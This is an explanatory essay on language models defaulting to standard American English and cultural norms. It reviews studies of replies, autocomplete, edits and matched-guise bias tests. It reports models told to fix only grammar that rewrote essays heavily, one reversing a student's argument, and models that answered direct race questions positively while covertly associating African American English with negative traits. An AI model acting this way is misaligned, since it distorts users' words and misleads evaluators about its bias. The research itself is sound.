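# Should Developers Align Language Models with Diverse Linguistic and Cultural Norms?

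## What is a writing norm, and how does a language model acquire a default one?

A writing norm is an expectation that members of a community share about how to write, such as which words to choose, how direct to be, and how to open a letter or ask for a favour. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing assistants, also follow such norms. For example, "Kindly do the needful and revert back at the earliest" is ordinary office English in India, but a model asked to make it more professional returns "Please complete the task and respond promptly". The example comes from Navneet, Chandra and Zhang's *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026), a study of how models edit Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English.

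Both sentences ask the reader to do the job and answer soon, but the new version drops three expressions that Indian readers would recognise. "Kindly" conveys respect between people of different rank. "Do the needful" is a set phrase for doing whatever is necessary, and it also carries a sense of obligation within a hierarchy. "Revert" here means "reply", which it does not mean in American English. The new version is still polite, because it says "please", but in a more general way. An American reader would probably find it clearer, but a colleague in Mumbai might find it a little curt.

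### Varieties, registers and standards

Linguists call any distinguishable type of language a "variety." In *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025) define a variety as a population of texts that share an external circumstance: who produced them, in what situation, or in what period. A dialect depends on the social background of the people who use it, while a register depends on the situation, regardless of who is writing. In debates about language models, "language variety" usually means a systematic form that a group shares, such as Nigerian English or African American English (AAE), and "dialect" means the same thing.

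Register is the more familiar idea in daily life. An email to a close friend may skip the greeting and use slang, while an email to an executive normally has a greeting and the right title, as Kulkarni and Raheja (2023) of the writing-software company Grammarly point out in *Writing Assistants Should Model Social Factors of Language*. Speakers of every dialect make such shifts. "Kindly do the needful" belongs to both a dialect (Indian English) and a register (office correspondence). The model was asked to make the register more professional, but it changed the dialect instead.

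"Kindly" is also a pragmatic marker, a word or phrase that serves a social purpose. In Singapore the particle "lah" adjusts how forceful a statement sounds, and in Nigeria "my dear" can signal solidarity. Navneet and colleagues distinguish such markers from words specific to one variety of English, such as the Indian "prepone" (to bring a meeting forward), and from grammatical patterns such as "discuss about". Pragmatic markers are easy to lose in editing because a sentence conveys the same facts without them.

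A standard variety is the one that schools, publishers and employers treat as correct, here usually standard American or British English. It is harder to define than it looks. In *The standard language myth*, a chapter of the late-1990s book *English with an Accent*, the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green compares it to a unicorn, because most people could draw one and the drawings would agree, even though no such animal exists. Dictionaries do not settle the definition. Merriam-Webster's tenth edition defined standard English partly by "the formal and informal speech and writing of the educated", without saying who counts as educated, and its editors judged pronunciation largely by listening to people on radio and television. Ordinary speakers are no more objective. In a survey Lippi-Green describes, 76 young white students from southern Indiana ranked the American states by how correct their English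 was, and put their own part of the country among the best and Mississippi last.

Lippi-Green calls the underlying belief "standard language ideology", a bias towards an idealised spoken language that does not vary, and argues that schools, the media and the courts promote it. Language models, however, mostly write. Written English has dictionaries, style guides and copy editors behind it and is more uniform than speech, so the unicorn comparison fits it less well. Even so, "standard" writing still allows many choices. British and American publishers differ over spelling and vocabulary, and no grammar book establishes that "please" is more correct than "kindly". *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) applies Lippi-Green's idea to the output of models and identifies standard American English as the usual default.

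Speaking a variety outside the standard often brings stigma or low status. Such varieties are called "minoritised", which refers to their status rather than their number of speakers. Indian English and Nigerian English, for example, are minoritised but have very many speakers. The older label "non-standard" is still common, but Lippi-Green objects that the label itself marks these varieties as subordinate.

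Linguists generally agree that no variety of a language is a defective form of another, because every variety has rules that its speakers follow and can break. In AAE, "she be working" means that she works regularly, and "she working" means that she is at work now. Mixing up the two would be a mistake in AAE. In 1997, after a Californian school board decided to take AAE into account when teaching standard English, the Linguistic Society of America stated in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* that AAE is "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and that descriptions such as "broken English" are wrong as well as demeaning. It added that the distinction between languages and dialects is mostly political. Swedish and Norwegian are called separate languages although their speakers generally understand each other, while varieties of Chinese are called dialects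 although their speakers may not.

This claim is only about grammar and expressive power. Some varieties may still work better than others with particular readers, and the same resolution acknowledged benefits in learning standard English and praised the school board for wanting to teach it.

### From text to a default style

A model's default style is how it writes when nobody has told it how to write. It develops over several stages of training.

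Developers first train a language model to predict each token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. This stage, called pretraining, uses an enormous amount of text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) gives a figure of more than ten trillion tokens for Claude Opus 5. At this stage the model has many styles but no default one, and it continues whatever text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes an example from a large pretrained model made by Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders.

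Grieve and colleagues argue that any collection of texts is a sample of some variety of language, even if nobody has identified which one, so a model trained on it is a model of that variety and not of "English" in general. Their argument is conceptual, not experimental. It implies that a model has no neutral English to fall back on, and that if its developer does not choose a variety, the mix of available text will determine it.

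The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to answer questions rather than just continue text. The developer collects example questions with good answers, and the model trains on them, again by predicting the next token. These examples teach a tone as well as the question-and-answer format. Another model in Lambert's book, which had been through this and later training, answered a question about the president in 2006 with two sentences, the first giving the name and the second the dates in office.

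The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on people's preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. The developer then adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and about preferences that are hard to put into numbers.

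A little arithmetic shows how it can produce one norm out of many. In the usual statistical model, known as Bradley–Terry, each answer has a single score r, and the chance that a labeller picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 70 of 100 labellers prefer a sentence with "please" and 30 prefer the same sentence with "kindly", the score gap that fits these choices is about 0.85 in favour of "please". The formula does not include who the labellers were, so the 30 choices for "kindly" only make the gap smaller, even if those labellers follow a different norm. A statistical review, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), similarly describes the method as inferring a hidden reward function from preferences that are noisy and may differ between people.

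Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The weight of this penalty affects how often the model uses the word that most labellers prefer. Suppose the earlier version used "please" and "kindly" equally often. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the best trade-off is to write "please" 70 per cent of the time, which matches the labellers. If the weight is 0.25, the best trade-off is to write it about 97 per cent of the time. The weaker penalty turns a clear but contested preference into a near-universal habit, although nobody decided that "kindly" was wrong.

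Average taste influences real models in more obvious ways. Lambert compares two versions of one model, the first with only fine-tuning and the second with preference training as well. Asked the same question, the second gave similar information at greater length, with numbered points and bold headings. According to Lambert, average users often like longer, more complete answers, and training matches the average preferences of many labellers even though some users want something else.

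Current practice is more complicated than these three stages. Some methods drop the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs of answers. An AI system may compare the answers in place of people, which is cheaper but can pass on the judging model's own biases, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Developers also repeat the stages. A newer kind of training, used for mathematics and code, rewards answers that pass a program's check. No such check exists for politeness, so training for it still depends on somebody's preferences. Developers still use preference data. Anthropic, for example, lists them among the training data for Claude Opus 5.

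These accounts are in some tension. Grieve and colleagues put most weight on the text a model first learns from, while Lambert puts most weight on later training. The accounts are compatible if the early text largely determines which varieties a model can write and later training determines which one it uses unprompted. In that case, a model may be able to write Indian office English but never do so unless a user asks.

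### Aligning with language, aligning with culture

In AI research generally, alignment means getting a system to behave in line with people's values and expectations. Developers use the word for the later stages of training. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that, after pretraining, it trains its models to act in line with the values in Claude's "constitution", a document the company wrote for this purpose. In the narrower case of writing, alignment means getting a model to read, assess, edit and produce text in line with the norms of the people concerned.

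A language norm governs how to say something, while a cultural norm governs what is expected or proper. Cultural norms determine, for instance, whether a junior employee may turn down a manager's request, or whether a business letter should ask after the reader's family. A model can get one kind of norm right and the other wrong. It might write convincing Nigerian English but give advice that only makes sense in an American office, or give sound local advice in American English.

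Linguistic and cultural norms are hard to separate in politeness. When a model replaces "Respected Sir" with "Hello", it changes the wording and drops a sign of deference that the writer may have owed the reader. Whether the change is an improvement depends on who is writing to whom, information the model often lacks.

Grieve and colleagues, in the 2024 preprint of their paper, link language and values more closely. They attribute much misalignment to a mismatch between the varieties of language in the training text and those of the society that uses the model, and they suggest that text from more groups would bring in more points of view. They concede that even a perfectly balanced collection of English would contain racist English, because some people write it. Matching how people write does not by itself determine which of their attitudes a model should reproduce.

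### Four tasks

A model can respect or fail a variety in four different tasks, and what counts as success is not the same in each.

Understanding means getting the writer's meaning right. Grieve and colleagues note that a model trained only on American English would be more likely to misread a British user who writes that they left something in the boot of the car. The standard for understanding is equal accuracy across language varieties.

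Judging means scoring, ranking or otherwise assessing a text or its writer. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) quotes the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro about a résumé scanner that marks down a job application written in Indian English. Unless the job requires a particular variety of English, the same qualifications should earn the same score.

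Text being edited already belongs to its writer, so the reasonable standard is to make the changes the writer asked for and leave the rest alone, including phrases like "Kindly do the needful."

Writing new text is the most difficult case. Ugwuanyi reports a test in which the linguist Maria Kuteeva had ChatGPT-4 reproduce an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The result exaggerated the features of that variety and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, which is not how Nigerian academics write abstracts. This was a single trial with an older model, but it illustrates why "write the way the user writes" is not always a safe instruction, since a poor imitation may be worse than plain standard English.

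### Developers, deployers and sensitive uses

A developer trains a model, and a deployer uses it in a product or service. Anthropic is the developer of Claude, and a recruitment firm that builds a screening tool on Claude is a deployer. Anthropic is also a deployer when it offers Claude through its own website. A deployer cannot redo the training that produced the model's default, but it can influence how the model writes by giving it standing instructions. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on political requests, the model acknowledged other points of view in 41.4 per cent of answers without added instructions and in 60.2 per cent on the company's website, where standing instructions call for even-handedness.

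A deployment is socially sensitive if the way a model reads or writes someone's words affects that person's opportunities, treatment, safety or standing. Examples include screening job applications, tutoring a pupil and recording a patient's symptoms, but not suggesting a rhyme for a birthday card.

The thesis is that developers have a responsibility to align language models with the varied ways people write, not only with one standard variety. On this view, the responsibility is greatest when models are deployed in socially sensitive areas such as hiring, health, education, justice and public services.

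## How strongly do models pull writing towards one norm?

A duty to align models with varied norms makes sense only if models don't already meet them. Researchers have tested this in several ways. Some write to a model in different varieties of English and study its replies. Others study how people's own text changes when a model suggests or edits wording. Still others ask models what people in different societies find acceptable and compare the answers with survey results. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

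### Replies to different varieties

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) ran one of the broadest early studies of how models reply to different varieties of English. It covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its numbers are out of date. The team collected everyday messages in ten varieties, two standard and eight minoritised, and asked GPT-3.5 to reply to about 50 from each. For each variety, they chose ten distinctive features of vocabulary and grammar, such as the missing article in the Kenyan "All I wish you is happy stay". Two reviewers counted these features in the messages and the replies, and the team averaged their counts.

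| Variety of English | Share retained | Features in replies, out of those in messages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | 230 of 295 |
| Standard British | 72% | 210 of 291 |
| Indian | 16% | 12 of 73 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 5.5 of 44 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 9 of 90 |
| Irish | 4% | 1 of 26 |
| African American | 3% | 2 of 63 |
| Scottish | 3% | 1 of 37 |
| Singaporean | 3% | 1 of 40 |
| Jamaican | 2% | 1 of 51 |

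The gap between 78 and 2 per cent somewhat overstates the contrast, because the American features include the "-s" in "that helps", which almost any reply in standard English will contain. The British figure is inflated for the same reason, since eight of the nine British features that survived are also normal American grammar. Spelling is a better guide. British spelling appeared in 45 per cent of the British messages but in only about 5 per cent of the replies. Ugwuanyi relays an account that ChatGPT often reverted to standard American English after being told to stay in British English.

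Low retention is not necessarily a fault. According to *DialectLLM* (2026), a project on generating dialogue in several dialects, expert linguists judged that as many as 90 per cent of the features in eWAVE, a large database of variation in English, are ones models should not reproduce. A model should understand a Kenyan user who drops an article, but it need not drop articles in its replies. The retention figures therefore measure how uniform the replies were, and only the users can say whether that uniformity was a problem.

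Fleisig and colleagues asked native speakers of each variety, at least 11 per variety, to rate replies on five-point scales. They rated GPT-3.5's replies to minoritised varieties worse than its replies to the two standard varieties, by 19 per cent for stereotyping, 25 per cent for demeaning content, 15 per cent for condescension and 9 per cent for comprehension. The stereotyping result did not hold for replies to AAE. Speakers of minoritised varieties also found the replies about 10 per cent more respectful, perhaps because standard English sounds respectful to many people.

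Telling GPT-3.5 to match the style of the message lowered its comprehension ratings by 6 per cent and raised its stereotyping ratings by 9 per cent. GPT-4 imitated the style better and scored 10 per cent higher than GPT-3.5 on comprehension, but also 18 per cent higher on stereotyping. One Singaporean rater called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply "slightly cringeworthy".

The study has some weaknesses. Its messages came from different kinds of source, including letters, social media posts and texts, so differences between language varieties are partly mixed up with differences between genres. It recruited raters through Prolific, a platform that did not operate in Nigeria, Jamaica or Singapore at the time, so the raters who spoke those countries' varieties were living abroad.

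### Do newer models still reply in standard English?

Mostly, yes. The most thorough follow-up comes from Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*. They wrote 287 requests and had each one put into standard American English, six other varieties, and an informal and a formal style, keeping the content the same. They then compared a model's replies to the different versions, ignoring any phrase that the reply had simply copied from the request. Their main measure is a convergence ratio:

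convergence = (D(replies to variety) − D(replies to standard)) / (D(requests in variety) − D(requests in standard))

D is the density of a variety's features, usually the share of possible places in which a feature occurs. For spelling, Singaporean English and Nigerian Pidgin, the team instead counted features per 100 words. A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they do not differ at all. Suppose AAE requests use AAE features in 60 per cent of possible places and the standard versions never use them. If replies to the AAE requests use them in 6 per cent of possible places and replies to the standard versions never do, convergence is 0.1.

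In five deployed chatbots, convergence was at most 0.009 for AAE and 0.053 for informal English. It was higher for British spelling (0.089 to 0.207) and highest for Nigerian Pidgin (0.116 to 0.502). The Pidgin result is a change from 2024, when models replied almost entirely in standard English. Nigerian Pidgin is often classed as a separate language, so the chatbots may be replying in the user's language, as they do when a user writes in French.

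Kou and colleagues also followed ten series of open models whose developers had released a copy after every training stage, which helps show whether early text or later training sets the default. In one series, OLMo-2-7B, convergence on British spelling was 0.171 after pretraining, 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.058 after preference training. Convergence on AAE was only 0.022 after pretraining and close to zero after fine-tuning. Later training thus removed most of the convergence on spelling and informality, but convergence on AAE grammar was already very low before it.

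The same model could still write AAE when asked. When the researchers told it to reply in the user's variety, it produced AAE features at 57 per cent of their rate in authentic text, compared with less than 1 per cent by default. They did not measure whether speakers would have liked the result, and the ratings from 2024 are a reason to be cautious about assuming so.

The team also measured what the preference stage of training rewards. For each request, they took two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English, and calculated how much that stage had raised or lowered the probability of each. After adjusting for how likely each reply had been beforehand, they found that the stage favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singaporean English in all ten series. If this is right, two users can get equally standard replies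 from the finished model even though training favoured matching one user's variety over the other's. The evidence is weaker than "all ten" suggests, because the team chose this analysis after registering their plans, and the registered analysis gave a clear result in only two series. The comparison also does not isolate prestige, since British and Australian English differ from American mainly in spelling here, while AAE differs in grammar.

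*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) used real speech instead of written requests. The study gave 100 six-turn extracts from recorded AAE conversations to GPT-4.1 mini and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without "reasoning", in which the model works through a problem before answering. The models had to identify AAE features and write the next turn of the conversation. All of them used less AAE than the human speakers. Gemini with reasoning was the best at identifying features, with an F1 score of 0.91. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many features a model finds with how many of its findings are correct.) But its continuations contained the least AAE and were the least varied, so in this experiment, at least, better recognition of a variety did not lead to more use of it.

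### Suggestions while people write

Unlike a reply in standard English, autocomplete changes the user's own writing by suggesting the next few words as they type. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had lived in their country all their lives. They randomly assigned each person to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

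Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the Americans gained more efficiency from the model's suggestions, but this depends on how efficiency is measured. Suggestions cut writing time by 35 per cent for Indians and 30 per cent for Americans, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Indians accepted 25 per cent of the suggestions they saw in a task, against 19 per cent for the Americans, and edited accepted suggestions in slightly more tasks. Each accepted suggestion therefore saved them less time, although the effect was small. For a similar overall saving, the Indians took more of their text from the model, with suggestions supplying 53 per cent of the characters against 42 per cent for the Americans.

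The shift in style is clearer. The researchers turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and measured how similar Indian and American texts on the same topic were. Average similarity rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. To find out which group's style had changed, they compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. With suggestions, the Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations towards the Americans' unassisted style, and the Americans' writing moved 0.12 towards the Indians'. Both effects are small, but the Indians' shift was larger.

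The leave-request email is the most informative task because it contains no festivals or dishes that would reveal the writer's nationality. A simple classifier distinguished Indian from American emails 82.9 per cent of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60 per cent of the time when they had suggestions. Since 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian, guessing "Indian" every time would have been right 55 per cent of the time. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain the drop in accuracy, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups and the fall was not significant among the Indians.

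The content of the texts also became more generic with suggestions, although people mostly kept their own topics. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival, yet the share of Indians who chose Christmas hardly changed, from 3 of 24 without suggestions to 5 of 36 with them. An unassisted text on Diwali mentions worshipping the goddess Laxmi and honouring cows, while an assisted one mentions lights, sweets, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth".

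The similarity results are less certain than they look. The statistical test treated about 7,000 pairs of texts as independent, but the pairs came from only 118 people. The Indian participants were also mostly graduates working on an international platform, who may already write more like Americans than most Indians do.

### Edits to finished text

Editing ought to carry the least risk of pulling writing towards one norm, because the writer has already made the choices. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) tested this as part of a project covering more than 880,000 texts. The researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer-science papers, all from before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro either rephrase them or fix their syntax and grammar.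 They then measured how widely the texts varied in complexity.

They report that variance fell significantly, by 21 to 50 per cent, in ten of the 12 main combinations of model, instruction and type of text. When Gemini rephrased stories, variance fell by less, and that fall could be due to chance. When Llama corrected the grammar of abstracts, variance rose by about a quarter.

The same project tested whether edits hide who the writer is by training classifiers to predict writers' traits from original texts and then applying them to the rewritten versions. F1 fell by about 6 points out of 100 on average, and by 9 points for age, which left the age classifier barely better than chance. Some loss is unsurprising, since any change of style will confuse a classifier trained on the old style. But the classifiers also erred in particular directions, more often taking the writer of a rewritten text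 to be older, male and a Democrat, with lower empathy and stronger moral concerns. Human readers might not make the same errors. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review, cites a related finding by Alvero and colleagues that college application essays written by models resemble those of affluent applicants.

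Some writers benefit from losing such clues. A person who expects discrimination may be glad that a text no longer reveals their age or politics. The objection to losing them is stronger when the writer did not ask for the change or cannot see it.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and made a better comparison. It used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021 and revised after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to see what each model did that the student had not. The models made larger changes than the students, and mostly in the same direction, while the students' small changes went in many directions.

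This happened even when the models were told to make only the necessary corrections. They cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 per cent, whereas in the students' own revisions no part of speech changed by more than about 5 per cent. The essays became less personal and more like reports. Claude Haiku changed the essays the least, and GPT-5 mini changed them the most.

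Studies disagree about whether edits preserve meaning. Sourati and colleagues found that 87 per cent of rewrites had a similarity score above 0.95 with the original, and concluded that the core content survives. Abdulhai and colleagues found altered conclusions. In one essay, a student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready. Asked to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because a similarity score mostly reflects topic and vocabulary, and a sentence with its argument reversed can still score very high.

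Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 native English speakers in the United States write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini as they liked. People who had the model write much of the essay were 69 per cent more likely than the control group to end up neutral on the question. They said the essay was less creative and less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with it. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the control group. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how heavily to use the model, so heavy users may have cared less about the question from the start. The experiment also shows that models pull writing towards one norm even when the writer already speaks the dominant variety.

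Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025), in *Research Borderlands*, tested whether a better instruction, one that names the audience, could solve the problem. They treated 11 fields of computer science as small cultures with their own writing habits, and interviewed ten researchers who publish in more than one field. They then asked five models to adapt the introductions of papers from one field to another, and compared the results with 81,178 real papers.

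The models changed the vocabulary correctly in almost every case, but nearly everything else changed in the same direction regardless of the target field. The models always shortened the text, mentioned fewer tables and figures, and made the prose harder to read. Introductions in machine learning, for example, average 695 words, against 602 in the other fields, so a text adapted for machine learning should usually get longer. One of the GPT models instead cut such texts by about 364 words on average. These results cover only standard academic English and models that are now old. They suggest that a model may learn a community's vocabulary well before its less visible habits, such as how much background to include.

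### Has writing in general become more uniform?

Laboratory tests cannot show how strongly models pull writing towards one norm, because people may ignore a model's suggestions or undo its edits. Sourati and colleagues therefore tracked three large collections month by month from 2018: 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles from the American site Patch, and 80,238 computer-science abstracts. In all three, the variance of writing complexity declined after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though in the abstracts this continued an earlier decline at a faster rate.

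Timing alone does not show that ChatGPT was responsible. The team used software to estimate the share of AI-written texts in each month, then ran a Granger test to check whether past levels of AI writing improved predictions of later variance over those based on past variance alone. They did for the stories and the abstracts, but not for local news.

The researchers suggest that editorial standards may have protected the news articles, but this is hard to reconcile with their reason for choosing Patch, which was that its articles are less regulated than those of larger outlets. Another possible explanation is lack of data. The Patch collection ended only a year after ChatGPT's release, and the test looked back 20 months in a 71-month series, which left very little data for detecting an effect. The failure to find one is therefore weak evidence against an effect of AI on local news. The other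 two results are only moderate evidence that AI had an effect, because a Granger test shows that one series helps to predict another, and some third development could still drive both.

Complexity is also a narrow measure. A fall in its variance shows that texts have become more alike in how complex they are, but not that Indian or Nigerian expressions have become rarer or that writers have moved towards American English.

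### Norms of behaviour and feeling

Cultural norms need a different test, because a model can describe a norm correctly in any variety of English. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday scenarios. Each scenario combined one of 15 behaviours, such as laughing, kissing or reading a newspaper, with one of 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society.

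The models made societies look too similar. Within each scenario, their estimates varied across societies only 43 to 49 per cent as much as the survey averages did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. The correlation between estimated and real differences averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relation. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking, possibly because people write more about cultural differences in kissing and flirting.

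The researchers repeated part of the test in local languages, for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. This made up between 22 and 69 per cent of the missing variation, depending on the model, but some of the added variation was wrong. In a smaller test with four societies, local-language prompts brought two models closer to the real differences but not the other two. No model reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia with either English or Arabic prompts.

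When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were closest to those they gave for the United States in three cases out of four, and second closest in the fourth. The ratings Americans gave in the survey were not especially close to these default ratings, ranking between 4th and 24th among the 90 societies. The default norm is thus American in a qualified sense, since it matches the models' ratings for the United States better than it matches Americans' own ratings.

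The survey samples were not nationally representative, and about 70 per cent of respondents were students. Asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its estimates, so the high share of students probably does not explain the result. The study also cannot show whether the models lack the knowledge or have it but express it badly as numbers.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, April 2026) found a similar gap between models and actual Americans. It started from a survey of 598 European Americans and Latin Americans that separated emotions that bind people together, such as friendliness and guilt, from emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger. Latin Americans expressed the binding emotions more strongly, and European Americans the individual ones. The researchers then asked six models to answer as a person from the United States,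 Mexico or Chile, 190 times per question.

All six models expressed the binding emotions more strongly for every nationality, which is the opposite of the pattern among European Americans. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may be responsible, since it rewards a warm and agreeable manner. This is a guess, but it fits the earlier account of how training turns an average preference into a habit. If it is correct, part of the narrow norm comes from what people like in an assistant rather than from any national culture.

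The models' answers were also much less varied than people's. The team measured this with the "effective number" of points used on a six-point scale, which is 6 if all the points are equally common and 1 if every answer is the same. For the United States, it was 4.94 among people and 2.79 among models. The comparison is a little unfair, because the human figure comes from many individuals and the model figure comes from giving models the same short description of a person repeatedly. Raising the models' randomness made little difference for most of them and did not reliably bring the answers closer to people's.

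Asking about Mexicans and Chileans in English gave better results than asking in Spanish, the opposite of the effect in the norms survey. The tasks differ, since one asked for a society's average and the other for an individual's feelings, but developers evidently cannot assume that translating a prompt will make a model's answers reflect the right culture.

### Which models do these findings describe?

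The finding about replies has the most support. Researchers have repeated it on chatbots in use in 2026, which still answer AAE almost entirely in standard English. The ratings of condescension and stereotyping describe only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and nobody in this group of studies has asked speakers the same questions about newer models. It would therefore be wrong to cite the 25 per cent gap in demeaning content as a fact about present systems.

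The newest evidence on edits covers GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, which are the smaller, cheaper models in their families, and the essays were all on one topic. The 21 to 50 per cent cut in variance and the shift towards older, male and Democratic profiles were found with models from 2023 and 2024. The experiment with Indian and American writers used GPT-4o, and the size of the effect, 0.06 on a similarity scale, may not carry over to a current autocomplete.

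The results on everyday norms cover the strongest models of early 2026, but they measure only how well those models estimate survey averages. A model that underestimates the difference between two societies might still give sensible advice to a user in either one, particularly if the user explains the situation.

So far there is little evidence that greater capability alone weakens the pull towards one norm. Reasoning made Gemini better at recognising AAE but less likely to write it, and GPT-5.4 compressed the differences between societies slightly more than GPT-5 did. These are only two comparisons, and the models are already ageing. Eriksson and colleagues used the newer GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 to check drafts of their paper, but did not test either on the survey.

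## What harm does a narrow norm do where the stakes are high?

A Kenyan user can usually follow a chatbot that answers in American English. More is at stake when a model judges people by their writing, as when a screening tool ranks job applicants. A model that treats one variety as the normal way to write may take another as a sign that the writer is, for instance, uneducated. Researchers have tested for this effect mainly with a method that linguists were already using on human listeners in the 1960s.

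### The matched-guise test

In the original test, people listen to the same message in two accents, dialects or languages and rate the speaker's character each time. Since the message stays the same, a difference in the ratings should come from the listeners' attitude to the accent, dialect or language.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test to language models by writing the same message in two varieties. One of their AAE messages begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and gives the reason "cus they be feelin too real". The standard American version begins "I am so happy" and ends "because they feel too real". The researchers put each version into the unfinished sentence "a person who says ... tends to be" and gave the model the two sentences separately. Neither sentence mentioned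 race. They recorded the probability the model assigned to next words such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

The last step is to compare the probabilities. Suppose the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.002 after the AAE message and 0.001 after the standard one. The ratio is 2, and its logarithm is about 0.69. A positive number means the model associates the word more with AAE, a negative number means it associates the word more with standard English, and zero means the dialect makes no difference. Because one pair is weak evidence, the researchers averaged over 2,019 pairs of tweets and several wordings of the unfinished sentence. They also ran the test on unpaired tweets, which differ in topic as well as dialect, and got similar results.

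The example pair differs in formality as well as dialect. Many Americans who do not speak AAE write "cus" and "feelin" in casual messages, so a model might be reacting to informality. Hofmann and colleagues checked this by testing features of AAE one at a time. Each one, including the "be" in "I be so happy", evoked the stereotypes. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce a pattern that could explain the results for AAE.

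### Jobs, guilt and sentencing

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The five adjectives that three of the older models associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Americans had put the same three words among their top five for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951.

The researchers conclude that the models' stereotypes are more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. The comparison is uneven because the experiments asked people openly about African Americans, while the models reacted to a dialect with no mention of race. People might also have shown more negative stereotypes on a test that hid its purpose.

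The team then asked the models to match speakers to occupations. The models associated AAE least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. Across 65 occupations, the strength of the association with AAE accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in prestige, a clear but loose relation.

In two further experiments, the models decided hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. They convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when the text was in African American English (AAE) and 62.1 per cent of the time when it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they sentenced the defendant to death rather than life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of cases for AAE and 22.8 per cent for standard English.

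These percentages come mostly from obsolete models. The sentencing result covers 72 combinations of model version, type of text and prompt, and only 12 of them involve GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. But the result went in the same direction for both of those models.

### Why questions about race missed it

When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". But they associated African American English (AAE) only with negative adjectives, such as "lazy". An evaluator who relied on direct questions would have concluded that the developer had solved the problem of racial bias.

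Training on human preferences seems to have widened this gap. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, on a scale of favourability from −2 to 2. The adjectives the models associated with African Americans improved from 0.22 to 1.05, while those they associated with speakers of AAE went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. They argue that people recognise openly racist answers and mark them down, but that the common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of AAE and standard English equally. Larger models processed AAE text more accurately than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

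### Two texts side by side

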